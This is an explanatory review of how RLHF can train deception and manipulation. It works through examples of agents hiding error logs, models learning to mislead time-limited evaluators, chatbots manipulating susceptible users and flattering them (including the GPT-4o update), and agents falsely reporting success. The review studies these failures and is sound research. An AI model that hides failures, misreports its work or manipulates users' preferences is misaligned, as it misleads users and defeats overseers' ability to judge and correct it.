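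### Hidden errors in a software installation

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards) with normal logging, or try to install it while discarding any error messages. The rater sees only the log. The drivers are worth 1, CUDA adds 10, a failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r, set to 1 here. Let h be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log has no message about CUDA.

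| What happened | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Return the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed, with or without error logging | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | Nothing | 1 | 1 − 6h |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | 1 − 6h |

A hidden failure looks better than a logged one when 1 − 6h > −4, which means h < 5/6 (in general, h < 5/(5 + r)). The next table gives the average return of each option for two probabilities that CUDA installs successfully.

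| Chance of success | Return | Stop | Log errors | Hide errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | True | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 50% | To a rater with h = 50% | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | To a rater with h = 90% | −4.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | True | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| 10% | To a rater with h = 0 | 1 | −2.5 | 2 |
| 10% | To a rater with h = 50% | −2 | −2.5 | −0.7 |
| 10% | To a rater with h = 90% | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

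When an attempt to install CUDA is as likely to succeed as to fail, the best option is to try it and log any errors. A very suspicious rater rewards this, but a moderately suspicious one rewards hiding the errors.

When success is unlikely, the agent should stop, but no value of h makes stopping look best. If an attempt to install CUDA fails, an agent that hides errors produces the same log as one that never tried, and if the attempt succeeds, its log is better. Stopping doesn't look best even to a rater with h = 0, whose belief would be exactly right about an agent that always stops. Because she trusts the agent, it loses nothing by hiding failures, so training moves the policy away from the behaviour that justified her trust. Lang and colleagues note that J_obs would equal J if the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, but she would then need a different belief for every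 policy that training might consider.

A KL penalty weakens this incentive without reversing it. Suppose the chance of success is 50%, h is 50%, and the reference policy hides errors once in 1,000 attempts and logs them otherwise. The trained policy hides them 96% of the time if τ is 0.1, but only 0.7% if τ is 0.5.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The two kinds of failure in the table are overestimation and underestimation. A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Either error is zero if there is no such excess. Let E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) be the average overestimation and underestimation errors, respectively, under a policy π.

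A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if the rater overestimates it more (higher E⁺) and it looks better to her (higher J_obs). Hiding errors shows deceptive inflation relative to logging in the 50% case with h = 50%, where E⁺ is 1.5 for hiding and zero for logging. The definition concerns the effect on the rater's beliefs and does not require the agent to intend it.

A policy shows overjustification if the rater underestimates it less (lower E⁻) but its true return is also lower (lower J). This happens in the 10% case with h = 90%. A rater this suspicious undervalues stopping by 5.4, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, with full logging, which shows the rater that it is not hiding anything. This lowers its true return by 3.5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's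 work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

Theorem 4.5 states that at least one of the two must occur whenever RLHF picks a wrong policy. Suppose observations are deterministic, π* is truly optimal but does not maximize J_obs, and π_obs maximizes J_obs but is not truly optimal. Then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. The proof starts from the identity

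J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π),

which holds because G_obs − G is the overestimation error minus the underestimation error on every trajectory. By assumption, π_obs has a higher J_obs than π* and a lower J. The left side is therefore larger for π_obs, and so is the right side:

E⁺(π_obs) − E⁻(π_obs) > E⁺(π*) − E⁻(π*).

Either E⁺ went up or E⁻ went down. A rise in E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

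This argument does not depend on how the rater forms her beliefs, so the same algebra would apply to any mistaken reward, including the straight line fitted to a curved reward. Partial observability adds an interpretation of G_obs as what a person believes about the agent. The theorem does not specify how large the errors are, and it does not apply if the truly best policy also looks best.

### Modelling the rater's beliefs

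The developer could try to correct for what the rater cannot see. If her beliefs B are known, the loss can use the expected return for each observation in place of the return of the actual trajectory. Theorem 5.2 describes what unlimited comparisons then reveal. A return function fits all her choices if and only if it equals

G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. Some assignment of rewards to states must produce G′, and G′ must average to zero under her beliefs for every observation. The set of such functions is the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the true return up to a constant.

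In the paper's second example, which has no ambiguity, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a numerical library, either quietly or verbosely. Here a quiet installation logs only errors, so a success looks the same to the rater as no attempt. A verbose installation reports success, but the rater dislikes the long log. Relative to stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 4 and a failure −1. If half the attempts succeed, the quiet option is worth 2 on average and the verbose one 1.5.

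Let q be the probability that a silent log means a quiet success. The rater values stopping at 5q and the quiet option at 2.5q − 0.5, which is always lower, so standard RLHF never picks the quiet option. It picks the verbose option if q is below 30% and stopping if q is above 30%.

A developer who knows q can recover the true value of a quiet success. Every log except the silent one has a single explanation, so the comparisons reveal those returns directly. For instance, they show that a failed attempt to install NumPy at the start lowers the return by 1 compared with doing nothing. Because returns are sums of state rewards, a failed attempt after installing Python must also lower the return by 1 compared with stopping there. The developer can therefore add 1 to the return for that failed attempt to get the return for stopping. If q is 10%, the silent log appears to be worth 0.5 more than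 stopping, and dividing 0.5 by 10% gives the true value of a quiet success, 5.

The CUDA example leaves an ambiguity because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors. Suppose the rater thinks the two equally likely. Adding 100 to the reward for success with hidden errors and subtracting 100 from the reward for success with logging would not change any of her choices. In the 10% case, hiding errors would appear to be worth 6.6 and stopping 1, so a learner that settled on these rewards would hide errors and lose 4.4 in true return. If the penalty r for a hidden failure were 100, adding and subtracting 1,000 would make hiding look best and raise the true loss to 93.5. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which a return function that fits all the choices leads to a worse policy than ignoring partial observability would.

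Missing information is therefore harder to correct for than noise. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the return if each observation is a noisy version of the full trajectory, the noise is mathematically invertible, and the rater reasons by Bayes' rule from a prior that rules nothing out. If the observation function is instead deterministic and merges some trajectories, there are fewer observations than trajectories. The developer can then recover the return only with a further assumption about the return's structure, such as the sum over states in the NumPy example.

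### Errors in the belief model

Nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 shows that small mistakes do limited damage when there is no ambiguity. If the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, the inferred return G̃ satisfies

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q,

where Q does not depend on ρ. Q can be very large if the beliefs are close to leaving an ambiguity. In the NumPy example with q = 10%, a developer who assumed 11% would infer a value of 4.5 for a quiet success instead of 5, and one who assumed 13% would infer 3.8 and go back to verbose logging. With q = 90%, the silent log looks worth 4.5, and any assumption above 90% still leads to the right choice.

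Lang and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated rater whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. They trained on the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories, so there was no sampling error. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four settings, and the corrected version found the optimal one in three. The theory predicts ambiguity in the CUDA example, where the corrected version failed, and in one of the settings where it succeeded. The researchers attribute that success to luck. These experiments confirm the algebra but do not show that anyone could estimate a real person's beliefs well enough to use the correction.

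Raters on real tasks do not assign probabilities to entire trajectories either. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with a rater's beliefs about features, the properties of a trajectory that she cares about. The true return is a weighted sum of the features the trajectory has, and her feedback applies the same weights to the features she believes it has. The aim is to interpret her feedback as a judgment of the behaviour she thought she saw. The paper cites a 2017 experiment in which people watching a simulated robot hand sometimes believed it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball.

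The ambiguity vanishes if every feature vector that can occur is a linear combination of feature vectors the rater sometimes believes occurred. Suppose the features are "in front of the ball" and "grasping it". A rater with one camera might always believe that both are present or that neither is, so the developer cannot tell from her feedback how much weight she gives each one. If a side view sometimes lets her see that the hand is in front of the ball but not grasping it, her feedback determines both weights. The developer can then use them to score trajectories she saw only from the front.

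This correction again relies on realizability, since it assumes that her values are linear in the listed features. The developer must also be able to measure whether the hand really grasped the ball. Lang and Forré show that a more flexible belief model can replace the exact one, provided that it can represent every return and feedback function compatible with the true model and leaves no ambiguity itself. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large pretrained models, but have not tested this.

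### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

A person can also miss information that is in front of her because she lacks the time or skill to use it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs, and ten evaluators had ten minutes per program and could run tests.

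The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one fitted to human judgements on this task and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The table compares evaluations before and after RLHF. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

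| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed, so approval rose mainly because the evaluators overestimated the outputs more. They were trying at least as hard, spending slightly longer on programs after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the programs had become harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

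*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF. They found that the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passage at all. Under these conditions, a policy cannot learn to answer correctly and can raise its reward only by making its answers sound correct. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

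Chandna and colleagues reran the question-answering experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model. In the original setup, the learned reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but the slight drop in accuracy also depended on other details of the setup.

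The rerun had no human evaluators, so it does not show whether people would have approved more of the wrong answers that remained. It also did not cover the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The 2024 figures are good evidence that training can make errors harder for people to spot, but they don't reliably measure how often this happens when the policy could earn the same reward by being correct.

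The experiment also departs from Lang and colleagues' assumption that the policy knows more than the rater, because the policy often lacked the information it needed. A closer test of their theory would give the policy the full passage and the raters only part of it.

### More time, better tools and AI assistance

Theorem 4.5 no longer applies once the truly best policy also looks best to the rater. Full observation with correct beliefs would ensure this, but full records of only some trajectories can be enough. In the 10% CUDA case, suppose the rater gets a complete record of a random share of trajectories, and assume for simplicity that the learned reward is the average of her scores with and without the record. Stopping then looks best once she checks more than about 19% of trajectories if h is 0, 23% if h is 50%, or 35% if h is 90%. Lang and colleagues mention a similar strategy that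 mixes a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones.

More time helps when raters have the information they need but cannot get through it all. The passages in the question-answering task averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people 15 minutes to read, and the evaluators had three. But if a log contains no message about CUDA, raters cannot tell from it whether an error occurred, however long they spend reading.

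Tools can expose differences that the rater would otherwise miss, but only if they check the cases where those differences appear. A program that fails on 10% of inputs passes two random tests 81% of the time, but it passes 34 tests, the average number in the programming benchmark, only 3% of the time. A program that fails on 1% of inputs still passes all 34 tests 71% of the time. These rates hold only if failures are not concentrated on inputs the tests never cover, and rewarding programs for passing two easy tests encourages failures on such inputs.

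AI assistants can break a task into parts, write tests, criticize an answer or argue against it. Wen and colleagues list such methods but say few studies had tested them on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant's average accuracy can overstate its value during training. Suppose a critic catches 90% of a model's errors because it always catches one kind and always misses another. If training removes 99% of the first kind and none of the second, total errors fall by 89%, but the critic now catches only 8% of the remaining errors. If training also turned some of the first kind into the second, total errors would fall by less.

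A detector that works on one kind of deception can also fail on another. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations. It detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger. It did little better than chance on the model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF.

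Another proposal is to ask the policy what happened. Lang and colleagues say that getting a model to reveal what it knows is an unsolved problem, and their theory doesn't cover policies that report on their own actions. If the rater believes these reports, they become part of what she observes, and RLHF rewards whatever report makes the result look best. Randomly checking reports against the files or web pages would reduce this incentive if the policy can't predict which reports the rater will check.

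## Users whose preferences the system can change

An agent that hides an error changes what a rater believes about its work, but not what she wants. A chatbot that talks with the same person for months may also change that person's preferences. If she then rates it more highly, training on her ratings reinforces the behavior that caused the change. Raters' standards also drift because of news, fatigue or new instructions, but the policy doesn't influence that drift, so no policy earns extra reward by causing it.

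Giving old comparisons less weight, the usual remedy for drift, can make influence worse. It works when the newest labels are closest to the standard the developer wants to learn. But when the policy changes users' preferences, the newest labels come from users it has had the most time to change, while the oldest come from people who had hardly used it. The choice of discount factor therefore also determines how much users' earlier preferences count relative to their changed ones.

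### A decision process with changing rewards

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a single reward function. The policy maximizes the expected total reward over H steps, the horizon. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It adds the person's cognitive state θ, meaning her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions. (θ no longer stands for the weights of a reward model here.) Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition probabilities become

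T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t),

so the action a_t can change the person who judges as well as the state of the world.

Each R_θ can score any step, including steps at which the person is in a state of mind other than θ. For example, a sober person can have views about what an assistant should do for her when she is drunk. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes the expected total of R_θ, with θ fixed across all steps. The process is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. In that case, the best policy is undefined until the developer decides which states of mind count, and so is the suboptimality gap in the standard guarantee, which measures the distance from the best policy.

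More data cannot resolve this. Carroll and colleagues assume that the developer already knows every R_θ and how each action changes θ, so their examples involve no estimation error or misspecification. The developer could try to restore stationarity by making θ an input to a single fixed reward function, just as one could add the date to handle drift, but would still have to decide whether to score each step using the θ at that step or an earlier or later one. Carroll and colleagues prove that once the developer has chosen a rule for scoring whole trajectories, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent the problem if its state includes the history. The developer can therefore recover stationarity, but only after making a choice that the feedback doesn't determine.

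### The conspiracy example

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob scores the two actions as follows.

| Bob's state of mind | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

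The system should never show him such content if judged by his natural standard, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, but should always show it if judged by his other standard. No policy is best by both standards, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state, and the developer scores each step by the standard Bob holds at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks are scored in roughly this way.

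| Number of steps | Total if the AI never shows them | Total if the AI always shows them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Compared with doing nothing, influence earns 110 less reward at the first step and 90 more at each later one, so its total is higher when there are at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for deterministic processes with two standards, where the second cannot change back to the first. If the average reward the system can earn in the long run is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough, because the lasting gain eventually outweighs the temporary loss.

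A total of 800 instead of 100 doesn't establish that Bob is better off, because the 800 combines ratings from two versions of Bob as if they were on a common scale. By his natural standard, the same ten steps are worth −1,000. Both versions would also have a reason to report their ratings strategically. Natural Bob could remove the system's incentive to influence him over ten steps by rating the first exposure below −800 instead of −100, and the conspiracy theorist could restore it by raising his own ratings. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no natural end.

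### Locking in the first standard

An alternative is to score every step by the person's initial preferences. Ordinary reward modelling can be read this way, since the developer learns a reward and then optimizes it without changing it. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system does not influence his preferences.

If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, however, the best policy keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he returned to his natural state by chance, the system would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, even though he would now rate that at −100. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob will give the same answers as long as he remains a conspiracy theorist. They also describe a more realistic case, in which a therapy chatbot is trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of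 thought. The chatbot would encourage these patterns even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

Scoring outcomes by a person's original preferences doesn't remove the incentive to change the person either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. If he becomes one, his preferences will change and he will dislike the life, valuing it at −10 per step. A system that uses his original preferences will still persuade him to write poetry and keep him at it. Satisfying those preferences changes them as a side effect, and the loss by his later preferences can be arbitrarily large.

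### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring a trajectory. Several refer to the natural course of a person's preferences, meaning how they would have developed if the system had done nothing.

| Objective | What the rule maximizes or requires | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's score for each step at the time | Can pay for changing her so that later steps score higher |
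| Final reward | Her score for all the steps, by her standard at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Her score for all the steps, by her standard at the start | Can lock in a bad standard, or make her unhappy later |
| Natural-shifts reward | Scores by the standards she would have had without the system | Gives up on improving those standards, and still pushes the poet into poetry |
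| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering the natural course of her preferences | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Her current score for the current step only | Ignores delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | Scores by one standard that the developer selects | Someone has to justify the selection, and optimizing it can still change her |
| ParetoUD | No worse than doing nothing by every standard she could reach | Often permits only doing nothing |

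Final reward gives the strongest incentive for influence. In Bob's case, the system benefits from converting him even with a single step, because a converted Bob rates his own conversion at 100. Carroll and colleagues say that RLHF for language models resembles this objective, since raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. They also list RLHF under myopic reward. The resemblance to final reward is weak for paid raters who compare isolated answers, because one answer will rarely change what a rater wants. It is stronger when the same user chats with a system every day and her ratings become training data.

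Myopic reward prevents plans that accept a loss now for a gain later, so a myopic system would leave natural Bob alone. But it also ignores delayed harms. Clickbait attracts clicks today but makes users distrust later recommendations, and only a longer horizon takes that into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, but a longer horizon also makes it worthwhile to convert Bob. In another of the paper's constructions, influence gives a reward of -10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing gives 1 per step. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. No single adjustment of the horizon is therefore safe for all kinds of influence.

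ParetoUD takes the most cautious approach. It first keeps only the "unambiguously desirable" policies, those rated at least as highly as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to hold. It then discards any policy if another in this set is at least as good by every standard and better by at least one. The remaining policies may still change the person, but none of her possible selves would prefer that the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy left is to do nothing.

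All eight objectives thus fail, either by rewarding influence that the person may have good reason to reject or by ruling out so much that the system has little use. The examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a chatbot once someone has asked it a question.

### Training on simulated user feedback

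In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users' ratings of a chatbot to test whether training finds such strategies. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, language models gave its conversations something like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on those labels. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a good or bad label for each response rather than a comparison between two responses. Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations for the simulated users.

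| Task | What earned good feedback | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a harmful wish, such as drug use | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user takes the action and enjoys it at first | To leave out the risks and nudge the user toward it |
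| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

In those runs, harmful responses could get positive feedback from every user, which is unrealistic for the therapy task. The researchers therefore repeated the task with mostly sensible users, who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to behave harmfully with them and appropriately with the rest. Background details in the conversation showed which kind of user it was talking to, and the result held even when these details did not describe the user as gullible.

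A 2% share of susceptible users is enough if the chatbot can tell them apart from the rest, because it can encourage harm only in their conversations and lose no reward from the other 98%. If it couldn't tell them apart, encouraging harm would raise average reward only if the gain from each susceptible user were more than 49 times the loss from each of the others. With a KL penalty, a sufficiently flexible policy can still optimize its responses to each prompt separately, so a prompt's rarity doesn't affect the best response to it. Rarity mainly affects how soon training finds that response.

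It also makes the behaviour hard to detect. A random sample of 100 users would include two susceptible users on average, and none 13% of the time. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of mitigation. In the first, they mixed publicly available safety data into every round of training. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, the harmful behaviour in the therapy task fell only slightly. But the model's benchmark scores improved, so a developer relying on them might have concluded that the problem was solved.

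They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every task. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but training on the borderline ones that passed was enough to make the chatbot consistently harmful. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

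These experiments are strong evidence that optimizing exploitable feedback can produce targeted harm, but weaker evidence about changing preferences. The simulated users in the therapy and political tasks already wanted approval, and the booking task relied on what users could not see. Only the advice task had undecided users whose later ratings depended on what the chatbot had persuaded them to do. The researchers wrote this link into the simulation and call the setup unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, which should in theory lead to more influence, but training was unstable and harm did not increase much beyond its level at one or two steps.

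### Feedback from real users

Meta has since trained chatbots on reactions from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts whether a response will receive a "Love" reaction. Users give this reaction to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers added the predicted reaction to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, trained models that gave it different weights, and randomly assigned users to those models. Each model answered at least a million prompts.

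The lower weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and the higher one by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in offline tests, and helpfulness fell more at the higher weight. The responses became more positive and bubbly, and excessive optimization led to closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them.

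Because the assignment was random, the models caused the increase in reactions. But people may have left more hearts because they liked the responses more, because the responses invited hearts, or because their tastes had changed. To distinguish these, researchers could switch every group to the same model afterwards and compare their ratings of similar responses. If people who had used the bubbly model then rated plain answers lower than the others did, the model would have had a lasting effect on their standards.

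Meta's later work on its social chatbots relied less on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, trained mainly on annotators' comparisons and judged by how much users engaged with them. In seven-day trials, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. Predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation helped select training examples, but the paper calls the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question. A week is short for detecting changes in what users want, and higher engagement would not show whether they welcomed those changes.

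### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving user feedback was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably contributed, because they can favour agreeable answers.

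Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose flattery lowers the primary reward by 1 and raises the ratings reward by 2. With a weight of w on ratings and 1 − w on the primary reward, the net effect of flattery is 3w − 1, which is positive once w exceeds one third. Training would then turn from discouraging flattery to encouraging it, although no user's preferences have changed. (These numbers are hypothetical, since neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the weights.)

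The tests before launch did not reveal the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the positive results. The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs ratings and usage, so they shared a weakness with the new training signal, which is that a flattering model does well on both if people rate flattery highly.

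By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given immediate reactions too much weight and had not properly considered how people's interactions with the chatbot change as they keep using it.

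That admission does not show that ChatGPT had changed what its users wanted, because OpenAI reported no measurement of this. OpenAI established that it had added the signal, that its tests had missed the problem and that it withdrew the update. It is more tentative about the cause, calling its explanation an early assessment and saying the changes "may have played a part". The full release also lasted only a few days. People may enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it, or approve of an answer before they see its consequences, while their underlying preferences stay the same. The clickbait example fits this interpretation better than Bob's conversion does.

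OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if users eventually dislike flattery. But if they come to depend on it, their long-term satisfaction may be high because the system has changed them, and optimizing for it would reward the system for changing them. Testers with explicit behavioural standards could object in either case, and OpenAI also said it would let such concerns block a launch even when A/B results look good.

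### Influence that people welcome

A developer who tried to avoid these problems by forbidding any influence on preferences would make educational assistants and therapy chatbots nearly useless, because people often use a system because they want it to change them. A good teacher may leave a student interested in a subject she once found dull, and therapy can change what someone wants from other people. Carroll and colleagues note that such beneficial influence may be the main value of these systems.

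They illustrate the difficulty with an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want the trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them, including when she is tired. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge her, although others would object that it should respect what she says now. Diana's scores are exactly the same as Bob's, including −100 for a nudge when she is tired and 100 when she is energized. Any objective that uses only these numbers must therefore treat the two cases alike, so one that protects Bob also keeps the trainer from nudging Diana.

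The cases differ in facts that the reward functions leave out, which might include whether the system told the truth, whether the person could easily stop, or whether she had asked for help with this goal beforehand. A richer model could in principle include such facts, and Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people express preferences about how their own preferences change. But they doubt that a developer could elicit everything relevant for an open-ended system. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

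*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that alignment remains underdetermined until someone specifies which evolving preferences should count. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from a single user to a population, where preferences differ and social connections matter. It criticizes personalization that targets each user's currently inferred preferences, because this ignores changes in the user and in society. A system that follows such a target closely may satisfy people now but make it harder for their preferences to change later.

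## A reward learned in one setting and used in another

A reward model can also fail when the setting changes, even if nobody's preferences do. A developer might train it on English conversations, then use it on Hindi prompts or to train an agent that runs commands. The standard guarantee applies to policies evaluated on the same prompts and possible responses that the comparisons were drawn from. A new setting can change the prompts, the effects of actions and the available actions, and each change removes a different part of the guarantee.

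If only the prompts change, the bound on the reward weights still holds because the true weights do not change. The bound on the policy also holds if the developer computes the coverage factor with the new prompts, but that factor may be large. If a feature differs between the two responses in only one of every 10,000 comparisons, the error in its weight can be about 100 times the error for a feature that differs in every comparison. This matters if the feature often determines which answer to the new prompts is best. Under misspecification, the best-fitting weights also depend on the prompts, so more of the old data would not help.

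The true reward of an action can change if the action has different effects in a new setting. A command that deletes temporary files in a test environment might delete customer records in production. The theorem assumes each prompt-response pair has one true reward, so even a perfect estimate of r* from the test environment would be wrong in production. The developer can restore a fixed r* by attaching rewards to outcomes instead of commands, since raters value intact records equally in both environments. But the developer then needs comparisons that show how raters value each outcome that can occur in production.

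Adding new actions doesn't change the rewards of the old ones, but it can change which policy is best. If the best policy now uses a tool that appears in none of the comparisons, coverage fails. Realizability may fail too, because a function class that contained r* on the old responses may not contain it on the larger set.

### Done and reported done

Suppose an agent attempts tasks in a simulator, and the simulator writes the final report, so every report is true. One reward gives 1 when the task is done. Another gives 1 when the report says it is done. Both subtract 0.1 for the effort of an attempt. Under either reward, a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers a successful attempt to a failed one 73% of the time. Any dataset from the simulator is as likely under one reward as under the other, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two.

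The developer then gives the agent real tools and lets it write its own reports. Attempts succeed 60% of the time.

| Behaviour | Reward for done | Reward for reported done | Average of the two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try, then report truthfully | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try, then report success either way | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Report success without trying | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The best policy under the first reward is to try, and under the second it is to claim success immediately. If the learner splits the credit evenly, as one that favors small weights would, the best policy is to try and then report success whether or not the attempt worked, so users would get a false report 40% of the time.

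In the simulator, the features "done" and "reported done" have the same value in every trajectory. The comparisons therefore determine the sum of their weights but not how it is divided between them, and the coverage factor is infinite for any policy that reports falsely. Truthful reporting keeps the two features equal, so its value is 0.5 however the weight is divided. If the permitted weights include some that penalize a false report, the other two behaviours have a lower worst-case value, so pessimism favours truthful reporting.

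Pessimism works only if the reward model has both features. If it has only "reported done", it fits every comparison from the simulator and represents the true reward there exactly, whichever of the two rewards is true. That leaves no uncertainty for pessimism to act on. Once false reports are possible, the same model overrates each one by 1 if the rater cares about the task. A class of functions can therefore satisfy realizability in one setting and violate it in another.

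A few comparisons would show which of the two rewards the rater has, if each asked her to choose between a false claim of success and an honest report of failure after the same failed attempt. She chooses the false claim 50% of the time if she cares only about whether the agent did the task, and 73% of the time if she cares only about whether it reports success. About 19 comparisons are enough to separate these rates by two standard errors. But she must be able to see whether the agent did the task, because otherwise the two rewards again produce the same choices.

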